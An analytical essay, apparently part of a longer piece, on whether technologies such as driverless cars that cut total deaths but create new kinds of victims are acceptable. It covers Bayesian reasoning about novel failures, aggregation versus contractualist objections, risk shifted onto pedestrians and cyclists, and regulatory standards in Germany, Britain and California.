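Identified victims may also move people more than statistical ones. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people gave about twice as much money after reading about one hungry girl as after reading statistics about hunger in Africa. A replication with about a thousand people, published in 2023, found no such difference. Even if the effect is real, these experiments measured generosity, and a person can feel great sympathy for the pedestrian whom Cruise's car dragged without concluding that the cars should be taken off the road.

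Slovic had offered another explanation in 1987, arguing that people treat some accidents as signals. A train crash can kill many people and cause little alarm beyond their families and friends, because people broadly understand how trains crash. A minor accident at a nuclear reactor can cause far more alarm if people take it as a sign that nobody fully understands the reactor and that worse may follow. On this account, people may judge the number of deaths correctly and still be alarmed about future accidents.

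### Surveys of Americans

Shariff and colleagues cite polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Between those polls, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In the survey that PPI cited in 2026, 61% of drivers were afraid. If these polls are comparable, the extra fear eventually faded, but after hundreds of millions of driverless miles, fear is barely lower than it was before the crash. The suspensions of COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 seem to have had a smaller effect on confidence.

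*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) used a 2024 Pew Research Center survey to sort 5,255 Americans into four groups by their views of AI. The largest group, with 43%, had moderate concerns, and another 29% were extremely alarmed. People who worried more about AI also worried more about speeding, drunk driving and other ordinary dangers on the road. But whether they thought AI would drive better than a human depended on how much they trusted AI, not on how much they worried about it. Liu, Wang and Vincent had similarly found that trust explained which risks people accepted better than fear did.

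Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, asked whether people who think badly of human drivers have a better opinion of automated ones. About half of Americans believed that driving in their area had become less safe over the previous five years. People who worried about local driving tended to have a slightly better opinion of AI drivers but less enthusiasm for AI in general, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Publicizing the failings of human drivers may therefore do little to increase support for driverless cars.

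### When one failure is strong evidence

In *Moral heuristics*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) argues that people make moral judgments with mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes produce serious errors. He concedes that it is hard to find a case where everyone would agree, on reflection, that a strong intuition was wrong. In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, Koehler and Gershoff (2005) reply that it may be reasonable to avoid safety products that might betray their users.

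In the vaccine and airbag experiments, participants knew the exact risks, so an injury could teach them nothing new. After a real accident, people can learn something about the risk itself. Suppose that a new driverless system has a 5% chance of containing a serious hidden defect. One of the cars then fails in a strange way, and such a failure is 20 times as likely if the defect exists. Bayes' rule, which tells us how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, multiplies the odds of a defect by 20:

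*(0.05 / 0.95) × 20 = 20 / 19*

Odds of 20 to 19 are a probability of 20/39, or about 51%. We can check this by imagining 1,000 such systems, of which 50 have the defect. If 40% of the defective systems (20) and 2% of the other 950 (19) failed in this way during their first year, 20 of the 39 failures would come from defective systems.

The failure matters much more because every car runs the same software. Suppose 4,000 human drivers each have an independent 5% chance of some dangerous flaw, so we expect 200 to have it. If one driver has a strange crash, the chance that this driver is flawed rises to 51%, but the expected total rises only to about 200.5. If 4,000 cars run the same program, either all have the defect or none does, so one such crash raises the expected number of defective cars from 200 to about 2,050. It can therefore be reasonable to react much more strongly to a machine's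 strange failure than to a human's, as Slovic's idea of a signal suggests.

The 5% and the factor of 20 are assumptions. If the initial chance of a defect was 1%, the failure raises it to 17%. If the failure is only five times as likely with a defect, it raises a 5% chance to 21%. A crash that is equally likely with or without a defect shouldn't change the estimate. When Cruise's car hit the pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her, the collision was fairly weak evidence of a defect, since Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too, but the dragging was strong evidence.

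A 51% chance of a defect does not show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, either. Whether to stop them also depends on how much harm the defect would do and how much a pause would sacrifice. In Cruise's case, a short pause would have sacrificed very little.

### What a clean record should do afterwards

By the same rule, people should worry less as a fleet drives on without another such failure. Suppose a defective fleet would fail in this way once every million miles on average, and a sound fleet once every 20 million. The chance of a defect then falls from 51% back to 5% after about 3.2 million miles without a recurrence. This takes longer if the defect causes failures less often.

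| Average distance between such failures in a defective fleet | Miles without a recurrence before the chance is back to 5% | Time at Waymo's four million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 3.2 million | Less than a week |
| 10 million miles | 32 million | 8 weeks |
| 100 million miles | 315 million | 18 months |

If someone is as worried after the AI has driven for years without another failure as they were on the day it failed, they are making much the same error as the participants who watched the model beat them and still bet on themselves.

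However, miles driven are evidence about a defect only if they include the conditions that trigger it. Cruise's cars could drag someone only after hitting them, so a million miles without a collision would have revealed almost nothing about this fault. Staged collisions with dummies would have tested for it much faster. If engineers find and correct the cause, and the new software passes such tests, people can become less worried well before the fleet has driven the distances in the table.

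Bayes' rule therefore supports taking a strange failure more seriously than a familiar one, especially when the system is new and its copies are identical. It also supports pausing while engineers look for the cause, if the pause does little harm, and being more suspicious of a company that hides a failure, as Cruise did.

It gives much less reason to distrust every company's cars because one company's car failed, as many Americans may have done in 2018. Different companies write different software, though they may share some methods and therefore some mistakes. Repeated news coverage shouldn't count either, since a hundred articles about one crash are still evidence of only one crash.

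This reasoning also cannot justify refusing a vaccine that would kill five children in 10,000 when ten would die without it, as some participants did. The experimenters had fixed the risks, so the vaccine could have no hidden defect. Some participants may have doubted the numbers, which would be sensible outside the laboratory, since early estimates of RotaShield's risk differed by a factor of four. But a participant who believed the numbers and still refused would need a moral reason for preferring the larger number of deaths.

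## When fewer deaths overall justify new victims

Some philosophers object to *aggregation*, which means adding up the harms and benefits to different people and choosing the policy with the best total. The net-safety argument relies on aggregation, so its defenders need to answer this objection.

### Counting each death equally

If everyone's death is equally bad, 600 deaths a year are better than 1,000, whoever dies and whatever kills them. A government that refuses an AI system that would achieve this reduction spares the 50 people who would die in ways no human would have caused, but it leaves 450 others to die in familiar ways.

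*Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) goes further, comparing driving an ordinary car when a safer automated one is available to driving drunk when one could drive sober. It concludes that this would be wrong and that governments could justifiably ban the sale of new ordinary cars, for much the same reasons given for compulsory vaccination. The strength of the comparison with drunk driving depends on how much safer the automated car is. On Waymo's figures, human drivers have more than five times as many injury crashes as its cars, so the comparison is not absurd. At RAND's threshold of 10%, the human would be only 11% more dangerous than the machine, a much smaller difference than that between drunk and sober drivers.

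The usual objection to aggregation is that it lets enough small benefits outweigh a death. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, imagines a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. If we add up well-being, preventing some number of headaches is worth Ann's life, which many people find absurd. The objection doesn't apply when we compare deaths with deaths, but it does when the main benefit is convenience. If chatbots did cause some suicides, a company could answer the families with evidence that chatbots had prevented others, if it had any, but not by pointing to millions of students who had finished their homework sooner.

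### Risk moved onto pedestrians

*Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) describes an automated car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but Goodall thinks it may still be unacceptable because one group of road users should not benefit at another's expense.

The objection is strongest if the pedestrians are a separate group from car users. Suppose 200 million people travel by car, 10 million never do, and all 100 extra deaths are among those 10 million. Each car user's yearly risk of death falls by 5 in a million, while each non-user's rises by 10 in a million. Non-users get nothing in return for this added risk, which is twice the size of each car user's reduction.

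A defender of the car can reply that most people both walk and ride. If the extra pedestrian deaths were spread evenly over all 210 million people, a car user's added safety as a passenger would be about ten times their added risk on foot. This reply works for car users, but people who never travel by car, including some who are too old or too poor, would still be worse off.

Another reply is that nobody chose today's division of risk for its fairness, so there is no reason to protect it. This is true, but it hardly justifies the car in Goodall's example. Drivers already impose much of the danger that pedestrians face, so a fair redistribution would probably shift risk away from pedestrians. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) summarises a 2020 European Commission report, which recommends both that no category of road user should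 face more risk and that automated vehicles should help correct existing inequalities.

A technology can also appear to transfer risk when it does not. By Goodall's figures, buses injure 70 people outside the vehicle per 100 million miles, compared with 36 for cars, although bus passengers are much safer than car passengers. But a bus that replaces more than two cars makes the street safer for pedestrians too. The relevant measure is how each group's risk changes once people have switched to the new technology, which the rate per vehicle may not show.

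Waymo's record on city streets shows no shift of risk onto pedestrians or cyclists, but freeways may be different. Koopman and Widen listed road workers among the groups who should not bear extra risk, more than two years before California acted over Waymos in construction zones. They also describe risk shifting over time, when a company exposes current road users to extra danger so that its software can learn to protect future ones. Early deployment in RAND's model avoids this because the cars are safer than human drivers from the start.

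### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed *contractualism*, which holds that an action is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains two of its rules. People can object to a principle only on their own behalf, so ten million people with slight discomfort cannot combine their complaints. People also cannot reasonably reject a principle because it burdens them if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Together these rules forbid killing one person to spare any number of people slight discomfort.

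They are harder to apply when nobody knows who will be hurt. Rüger discusses an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
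| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| 3 | 999,000 children are unharmed, and 1,000 whom doctors can already identify die | Certain death | Death |

Frick compares people's prospects beforehand and chooses vaccine 2. If full health is worth 10 to a child and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, vaccine 1 gives every child 8, while vaccine 2 gives every child an expected 9.99. A doctor can tell each family that vaccine 2 was the best choice for their child. Judging by outcomes favours vaccine 1, because about 1,000 children will almost certainly die if vaccine 2 is chosen, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. Scanlon originally judged by outcomes but, according to Rüger, later changed his mind and credited Frick.

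The net-safety argument holds up well under Frick's method if everyone faces the same risk. When deaths fall from 1,000 to 600 among ten million people, each person's yearly risk drops by 0.4 in 10,000, and nobody has reason to object. The total saving is this individual gain multiplied by ten million, so the contractualist and the aggregator must agree. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many contractualist principles are "aggregation by a different name", which is a fair description here. Contractualism and aggregation diverge when a policy raises some people's risk, as it does for Goodall's pedestrians.

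Rüger mainly objects that Frick's verdict can depend on ignorance. A villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of them weak. He will either shoot at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, permanently disfiguring the hostages with flying glass but leaving them with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires us to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so Frick's method implies that we should let Zeta die. Rüger cannot see why painting the boxes should change whether we ought to save her.

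The objection matters in practice because a company could make its product easier to justify by not finding out whom it endangers. Before doctors learned that the clots of 2021 mostly affected younger women, for example, the vaccine might have seemed worth taking for everyone. Frick accepts ignorance as an excuse when a test to identify the victims would be very expensive, but a company that skipped a cheap test would not have that excuse.

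Judging by outcomes has the opposite problem of seeming to forbid too much. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm when a piece of a passing aeroplane hits him. If ten million people like Jeb each face a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury, we should expect about ten of them to be injured. Losing an arm is worse than missing a holiday, so the outcome view appears to rule out air travel.

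Endörfer replies that the view is more permissive when both sides face equally serious harms. If speeding ambulances kill one person but slow ones would let two die, the strongest complaints are equal, and the second death can break the tie. On this reasoning, the outcome view accepts the system that cuts deaths from 1,000 to 600. It would apparently also accept Goodall's car, since 1,000 deaths weigh against 100. Frick's method, however, would reject the car if the pedestrians were a separate group who each lost more than a car user gained. Some contractualists reject tie-breaking, but without it they would have trouble defending speeding ambulances.

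### Consent and fair exchange

A passenger who books a robotaxi accepts its risks, but a pedestrian crossing in front of it does not. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that people have a right not to have risks imposed on them. According to *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically* (Lundgren, 2020), Hansson thinks other considerations can override this right only under specific conditions. His central idea is a fair exchange, in which you may expose me to the danger of your driving because I expose you to the danger of mine, and we both benefit from being able to drive.

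A robotaxi company doesn't fit this pattern well. Its cars endanger pedestrians, who don't endanger its shareholders in return, and the shareholders also keep the profits. The best reply is that pedestrians can benefit without riding or investing, because their own risk falls if the taxis replace more dangerous human drivers. This reply fails for any group whose risk the cars increase.

Requiring everyone's actual consent would not work, because one refusal could stop any car, human-driven or not. Fried makes a similar criticism of strict contractualist principles, which she says would rule out all action if they applied to ordinary risky conduct. A public decision by an accountable body is a reasonable substitute if the people exposed can find out what the risks are. Cruise undermined even this indirect form of consent when it concealed the dragging in 2023.

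Fair exchange also raises the question of what a victim should receive. In Endörfer's example, an airline could promise $500,000 to anyone injured by falling debris, or it could pay everyone under the flight path fifty cents and give the injured nothing more. If each person's chance of injury is one in a million, both offers have the same expected value, so a contractualist who looks only at prospects has no reason to prefer the first. Endörfer finds it callous to tell a man who has lost an arm that he has already had his fifty cents, and this seems right. Risk aversion partly explains why most people would prefer the promise of the larger payment, but we would still owe the injured man help even if he had been willing to gamble.

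### Faults that were cheap to fix

A victim has a different complaint if the company could easily have prevented the injury. Endörfer quotes the philosopher Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk when a similar benefit was available at a lower one. Lundgren gives the example of the Ford Pinto, a car that could explode. Ford knew about the danger and could have protected against it, but decided not to after a cost-benefit analysis, and a Pinto later exploded with teenagers inside.

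A new victim can accept that the product saves lives overall and still object to being harmed by it. Koopman and Widen point out that courts do not weigh a driver's good record against a particular crash when deciding guilt, and that saving a thousand lives does not earn anyone "a coupon for one free homicide". They think the same rule should apply to software that drives negligently.

The defender's best reply is that no product is free of faults and that fixing them takes money and time. The forum post *Risks and impositions* quotes a passage in which Scanlon makes the related point that someone injured despite a company's precautions has a reason to demand stricter ones, but those who benefit from the project have reasons to object to ever stricter demands. So the injured person's complaint is much weaker if the fix would have been very expensive. Goodall (2017), in *Risk Management*,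 reports that the US transport department values preventing one death at $9.6 million. By that standard, a $100 million repair is worth making if it prevents 50 deaths but not if it prevents five.

An aggregator should also want quick repairs. If a week's engineering work could prevent 25 of the 600 deaths, the best policy is the one with 575 deaths, and the fact that 600 is fewer than 1,000 doesn't justify skipping the repair. During that week, an aggregator would keep the system running if withdrawing it would cause more deaths than the fault would, as might have been true of Waymo's freeway service. Someone who gives special weight to avoidable harm would accept some extra deaths to avoid knowingly running a defective system. This disagreement hardly matters for a week's pause, but it would matter a great deal if the repair took five years.

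### Other ways to save the same lives

Perhaps society can reduce road deaths without creating new victims. Lundgren argues that we should compare automated cars with the human-driven cars we could have, not with those we have now. Human error causes about 93% of American crashes. About a third of those errors involve intoxication, 30% involve speeding and 20% involve distraction. Alcohol locks, speed controls and attention monitors could prevent many of these crashes.

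*Selling AI* (Bailey and Erickson, 2019) makes a similar case for better roads. American road deaths peaked in 1972 and then fell for decades because of seat belts, airbags, safer roads and stricter laws, without any AI. Minnesota cut deaths by 40% in ten years after it began designing roads so that drivers' inevitable mistakes rarely kill. *Selling AI* also reports that fatal crashes fell by 100% at Maryland intersections that became roundabouts. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because fatal crashes at any one intersection are rare, but roundabouts do make the remaining collisions less severe.

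Some of an automated car's advantage may come from equipment that a human driver could also use. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet with 10% fewer deaths than ordinary traffic, entirely because its cars have automatic emergency braking. The software drives worse than a person would in the same car, but the automatic braking more than makes up for it. They cite an analysis of one driver-assistance system in which crashes were an estimated 11% more frequent with the automation on than off. A fair comparison would therefore be with human drivers whose cars also have automatic emergency braking.

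The reply is that these alternatives save lives only if someone adopts them. Lundgren concedes that alcohol locks had been on sale for decades and that no country required them in all new cars. The alternatives might also save fewer lives than the best automated cars. Goodall calculates that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash only 33% less than the average. This figure includes very minor bumps, so it probably understates how much sobriety would reduce deaths, but it suggests that perfect behaviour would not make human drivers nearly 80% safer. Cities can also build roundabouts and allow robotaxis at the same time. The objection is stronger when the new technology takes scarce money or political attention away from cheaper measures.

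### Killing, letting die and blocking a rescue

Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. If they are right, the 50 strange deaths should count for more than 50 of the deaths the system prevents. They would have to count nine times as much to cancel the 450 familiar deaths. Some people would accept a ratio that high in other cases, since they would not let a surgeon kill one patient to provide organs for nine others. But unlike the surgeon, who chooses a victim and uses their body, a car company does not choose who dies, and the people its cars eventually kill may have had a better chance of surviving with those cars than without them.

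The distinction also applies differently to vaccines and cars. A vaccine that kills a child replaces a natural death with one that people caused. Most road deaths already result from somebody's driving, so a safer car replaces many killings with fewer. In the vaccine experiments, the same child faces the risks of both the vaccine and the flu, so a parent who refuses a vaccine less deadly than flu exposes their child to the larger risk rather than saving them from being sacrificed for others.

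A regulator who blocks a safer product is harder to describe. Bailey and Erickson quote Mark Rosekind, who asked in 2016, as head of NHTSA, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?" They reply that nobody is standing idly by, because engineers and policymakers are working on other safety measures. That is a fair reply to a charge of idleness, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the deaths the blocked product would have prevented.

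A regulator that bans a safer product cannot dismiss the deaths from delay as mere omissions. A ban is closer to holding back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns than to simply failing to help. But the product may also kill people who would otherwise have lived, as if the lifeguard were going to run over a sunbather on the way to the water. Whoever stops the lifeguard then protects one person at another's expense and has to justify that choice, and so does the regulator. In a technology's first years, the regulator also can't be sure that the product is safer.

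### Counting the backlash

Anyone who judges a deployment by adding up its harms and benefits across people has to count the effects of public anger, even when the anger is unreasonable. If a backlash stops the technology, the people the technology would have saved will die, and their deaths are as bad as any others.

Suppose a government planning over ten years can permit the system now and save 400 lives a year, or wait two years while engineers eliminate the 50 strange deaths a year, and then save 450 a year. If the public tolerates the strange deaths, starting now saves 4,000 lives and waiting saves 3,600. But if each year of strange deaths carries a 10% chance of a permanent ban, starting now saves about 2,600 on average. Waiting is better whenever that yearly chance is above about 2.4%. In RAND's scenarios, fear of a backlash was a weaker reason to wait because waiting took twenty years.

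Public anger at an AI's failures can be justified even when the AI reduces total deaths. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a hypothetical in which automated cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. The public would probably ignore the 30,000 lives saved, and it would be right to be furious, because the cars would have moved the risk onto children and would be breaking traffic laws in a way that engineers should be able to prevent.

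The same reasoning risks letting irrational fear set policy. Lundgren argues that we should take no guidance from a majority that prefers racist policies. Yet if residents threatened to ban robotaxis unless the cars avoided a minority neighbourhood, an aggregator who counted only the immediate deaths might have to give in. Counting backlash also rewards anyone who can stir it up, such as a rival taxi company. It can even seem to justify hiding a crash if news of it would cause more deaths than the crash did.

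An aggregator can partly answer this by looking further ahead. Concealed crashes tend to come out, as Cruise's did, and a government that gives in to one threat invites others. Forecasts of public reaction are also unreliable, as the fears about the 2021 vaccine pauses showed. A regulator should therefore want evidence that a backlash is likely before delaying a safer product to avoid it, and should first try to prevent the backlash. In *Risk Management*, Goodall advises engineers to admit in advance that new safety technologies always cause some crashes that would not otherwise have happened. People who have heard this may be less likely to treat the first such crash as proof that the company misled them.

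### Where most of the views agree

Aggregators and most of their critics could accept a new technology under five conditions.

| Condition | Why critics want it | Why an aggregator can accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm falls compared with realistic alternatives | Nobody should die for a benefit available more safely | This is the aggregator's own test |
| Risk falls for each exposed group | No group pays for another's safety | It costs lives only when a transfer is unavoidable |
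| The company promptly corrects known faults | Victims can complain of avoidable harm | Repairs prevent further deaths |
| The company discloses serious failures | People cannot accept risks that it hides from them | Regulators need accurate figures |
| Injured people receive redress | A small chance of harm is no comfort to the person harmed | It costs little and may prevent a backlash |

Koopman and Widen have a similar list but add that companies should follow the industry's own safety standards and should not shift the blame for their software onto test drivers or customers. Both requirements are sensible for cars. Standards matter most before the cars have driven far enough for anyone to measure how many people they kill.

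The hardest case is a risk transfer that nobody can remove. If the only way to save Goodall's 1,000 car occupants were to let 100 more pedestrians die, an aggregator would deploy the car, and a contractualist who judged by prospects might refuse. Cities usually have other choices, such as slower speeds where many people walk. If slower speeds prevented the 100 extra pedestrian deaths but made the cars less useful, so that they saved only 800 occupants, the net number of lives saved would fall from 900 to 800. Accepting that loss seems reasonable to avoid putting pedestrians at greater risk for the safety of people in cars, though a loss of 800 lives would be much harder to defend.

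## How regulators decide that a technology is safe enough

A regulator who accepts the net-safety argument must still decide what a company has to prove, and when. Five kinds of test are in use or have been proposed, most of them for automated vehicles, and the same cars can pass one and fail another.

### An imaginary fleet

Suppose automated cars replace every human driver in a region of ten million people, one million of whom cycle regularly.

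| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | 50 | 55 |
| Everyone else | 950 | 445 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

The cars also have a fault. About 200 times a year, one of them illegally passes a school bus that has stopped to let children off. The company has updated the software twice, and the fault came back both times. No car has hit a child yet. If each incident has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing a child, the fault adds 0.2 expected deaths a year, far too few to notice in a total of 500.

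No real regulator would have figures this complete, least of all before the cars were on the road.

### Comparing total harm

Positive risk balance comes from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel appointed by the transport minister. Koopman and Widen quote its rule 2, under which licensing automated systems is "not justifiable unless it promises to produce at least a diminution ..." compared with human driving, or "a positive balance of risks". Under rule 3, risks that technology cannot remove are acceptable if the balance is positive. According to iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the commission also called automated driving an "ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers do. This is a much stronger claim than rule 2, which only sets out when a government must refuse a licence.

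The imaginary fleet passes easily because it halves total deaths, and the extra cyclist deaths count only as part of that total. The commission had a separate rule against shifting harm onto people who don't benefit from automation, but it concerned what a car should do in a single unavoidable crash. It would not stop a fleet that kills more cyclists over time.

A company would need to drive its cars about 1.5 billion miles to have a good chance of proving that they halve the risk of death. Because of the word "promises", a regulator can license them earlier based on a forecast, but the soundness of that decision then depends on how accurate the forecast is.

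The easiest way for a company to exaggerate its safety is to choose a human benchmark that is easy to beat. Koopman and Widen report that Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as its safest. A company that kept to the safest roads and compared itself with the whole state would look safer than human drivers even if it drove no better. It could also leave out crashes that were legally someone else's fault. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, perhaps because the robotaxis brake for no visible reason. They want companies to have lower rates than human drivers of both at-fault crashes and crashes overall.

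Defenders of positive risk balance can accept these corrections. They object more to further conditions, because those can increase deaths. A regulator who rejected the imaginary fleet over five extra cyclist deaths would let 500 more people die every year.

### The careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

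The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out draft safety principles in June 2026, and the public could comment until September 9, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the principles to require that automated vehicles be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, or safer. The government proposes the first option, partly because nobody has defined a higher standard. This is still stricter than requiring the vehicles to match the average driver.

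The British government decided against a numerical target. Too few automated vehicles drive in Britain to show whether they meet one, and crash statistics would arrive only after the vehicles had been authorised. Officials would instead judge behaviour, such as whether a car obeys traffic law, anticipates hazards and takes care around children and cyclists. The agency that runs British driving tests has already adapted its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering comparing them with drivers good enough to begin training as driving examiners. Companies can produce this kind of evidence in simulation, on test tracks and in supervised trials, so this is a *workable standard*, one that a regulator can apply with evidence available before it has to decide.

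The imaginary fleet probably passes on outcomes, since it has 50% fewer deaths and Goodall's careful drivers crash only 33% less than average. But it fails on behaviour, because driving past a stopped school bus breaks the region's law. The government writes that no group's safety should suffer for the sake of the overall improvement, but the draft principle rules out only a "disproportionate increase in risk", and it is unclear whether a 10% rise for cyclists would qualify. The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to the principles, so they could still authorise a vehicle that falls short of one.

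The UK Government reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. This is the weakest step in the proposal. Driving examiners can assume that a person who handles forty minutes of traffic well will also know how to respond to a school bus. Software may perform perfectly in every situation the examiners thought of and fail in one they did not, and a company can train its software specifically to pass the test. The government's main answer is to keep checking the vehicles' safety. The transport secretary must report every year on how they perform, and regulators will have powers to investigate and penalise companies.

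The standard also has a reasonable claim to legitimacy. Parliament set it, and in an earlier consultation 56% of respondents favoured it and 39% opposed it. Participants in government workshops gave it moderate support, and more when they learned that it was higher than the average driver's standard. They also reasonably found the standard's wording somewhat ambiguous.

### Limits on individual risk

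Another approach is to limit the risk to each person, regardless of the total risk. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out three regions of risk in a 1992 document on nuclear power. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes an unacceptable region, a "broadly acceptable" region, and one in between where risks are tolerable "only when those risks are ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable).

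HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the scheme to other industries. Its guideline limit on the risk of death is 1 in 10,000 per year for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 per year for workers. For both groups, a risk below 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable. The duty to reduce risk is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis because, since a court case in 1949, British employers have had to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

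HSE doesn't approve cars this way, but we can apply its limits to the fleet. The average resident's yearly risk is 0.5 in 10,000, and the average regular cyclist's risk of dying on a bicycle is 0.55 in 10,000. Both are in the middle region, so the company must keep reducing them. The US transport department valued preventing a death at $13.7 million in 2024. At that value, ending the school bus fault is worth about $2.7 million a year, and the British duty would require the company to spend considerably more than that if necessary. A software repair shared among millions of cars is unlikely to be too expensive, so the fleet fails this test until the company fixes the fault.

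A limit on individual risk can give strange results when the old technology is dangerous too. A cyclist who rides three times the typical distance would face a risk of 1.65 in 10,000 from the fleet, which is over the limit, but human drivers already exposed that person to a risk of 1.5 in 10,000. Enforcing the limit against the new cars alone would help this cyclist slightly and leave almost everyone else in much more danger.

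Engineers can estimate the risk from a chemical plant before it opens because they know roughly how often its valves and pumps fail, but they have no such failure rates for new driving software. Companies can also make a risk look smaller by dividing it up. The operator of a plant with 50 separate hazards, each with a 0.5-in-a-million chance of killing a neighbour, could call each one broadly acceptable, though together they come to 25 in a million. The title of a paper by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, suggests that some safety engineers object to how such targets are used. Defenders can reply that a competent inspector will add the hazards together. They can also point out that a company must keep reducing risk even after it has beaten its competitors, whereas a company already safer than human drivers could pass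 a comparison of total risk without fixing anything.

### The safety case

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, requires the company that runs a nuclear site to build a safety case, which specialist inspectors then assess. Some proposals for frontier AI use the same method, and California adopted it for automated vehicles in April 2026.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to show, with argument and evidence, that its driving system poses no "unreasonable risk" of causing an accident, injury or death, or of worsening an injury. The company must cover equipment failures, dangers that arise even when everything works as designed, risks specific to AI, cybersecurity, and daily operations. The rules list 14 core elements, including likely hazards, testing, the role of remote staff, and the response to a crash.

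California regulators require road testing as well as paperwork. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires 50,000 miles of testing on public roads before a company can apply to deploy ordinary cars. The department's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), explains that companies must drive this distance first with a safety driver and then without one. The requirement for heavy trucks is 500,000 miles. A company that wants to add a new type of road must drive another 25,000 miles and update its safety case.

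Driving these distances can reveal frequent mistakes but not rare ones. On the roads where Waymo operates, human drivers would average about 0.2 injury crashes in 50,000 miles. At the American death rate, the imaginary fleet drives about 75 billion miles a year, so it passes a stopped school bus roughly once every 370 million miles. A 50,000-mile test would have about a one-in-7,500 chance of revealing the fault. The fleet would therefore probably get its permit, unless the company had thought to test for school buses. Once the fault appeared, the safety case would no longer be convincing, and the company would have to revise it.

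One objection is that the company writes the argument and chooses the evidence. California also asks only for a description of the evidence. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous", and that the department prescribes no safety standard because no single one covers these systems. The department may consult outside experts but doesn't have to. A company could build a persuasive document around its best results, and a department without enough engineers might not notice what was missing.

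The argument for a safety case is that the company knows its system best and a detailed rulebook would soon be out of date. Company representatives sign under penalty of perjury, and the department can demand more information. A safety case also makes engineers look for hazards before anyone gets hurt, which crash statistics cannot do. These are good reasons to require a safety case, but they make the quality of the review very important.

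### Several conditions at once

Koopman and Widen would make automated vehicles meet six conditions together. The table applies them to the imaginary fleet.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Less harm than human driving, with similar conditions and safety equipment | Passes, if the human-driven cars had similar equipment |
| "No net risk transfer onto disadvantaged or vulnerable groups" | Fails, because more cyclists die |
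| "Vanishingly small instances of negligent computer driver behaviour" | Probably fails, because of the school buses |
| Conformance to the industry's own safety standards | Depends on how the company built the cars |
| No unreasonable risk from any specific behaviour | Fails, because the company has not fixed a known fault |
| Attention to ethics and fairness, including transparency and accountability | Depends on how the company behaves |

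In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues against combining such conditions into a single score. Any score needs weights, and some weights would let a company make up for running red lights by protecting its passengers better. He prefers a minimum for each condition, and sees no reason to wait for perfection once a company has met every minimum.

He also shows why a regulator can't rely only on finding specific faults. If every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old, the roads could become much more dangerous, but there might be no particular defect for a recall to correct. The regulator would see the problem only by comparing total harm.

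An auditor can check compliance with standards before deployment, but measuring the effect on cyclists takes far longer. If cyclist deaths rose 10% from 50 a year, researchers would need about 13 years of data, even from the whole region's traffic, to have an 80% chance of confirming the increase. Injury data would give an earlier warning.

Opponents of a technology can exploit the rule about groups by dividing the public into more groups. If a regulator tests 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will seem worse off when none is. Companies can instead choose groups so broad that they hide the people who are worse off. The regulator should therefore name the groups before seeing the data. Koopman's later version of the rule also helps, because it rules out only a "substantive" increase in risk.

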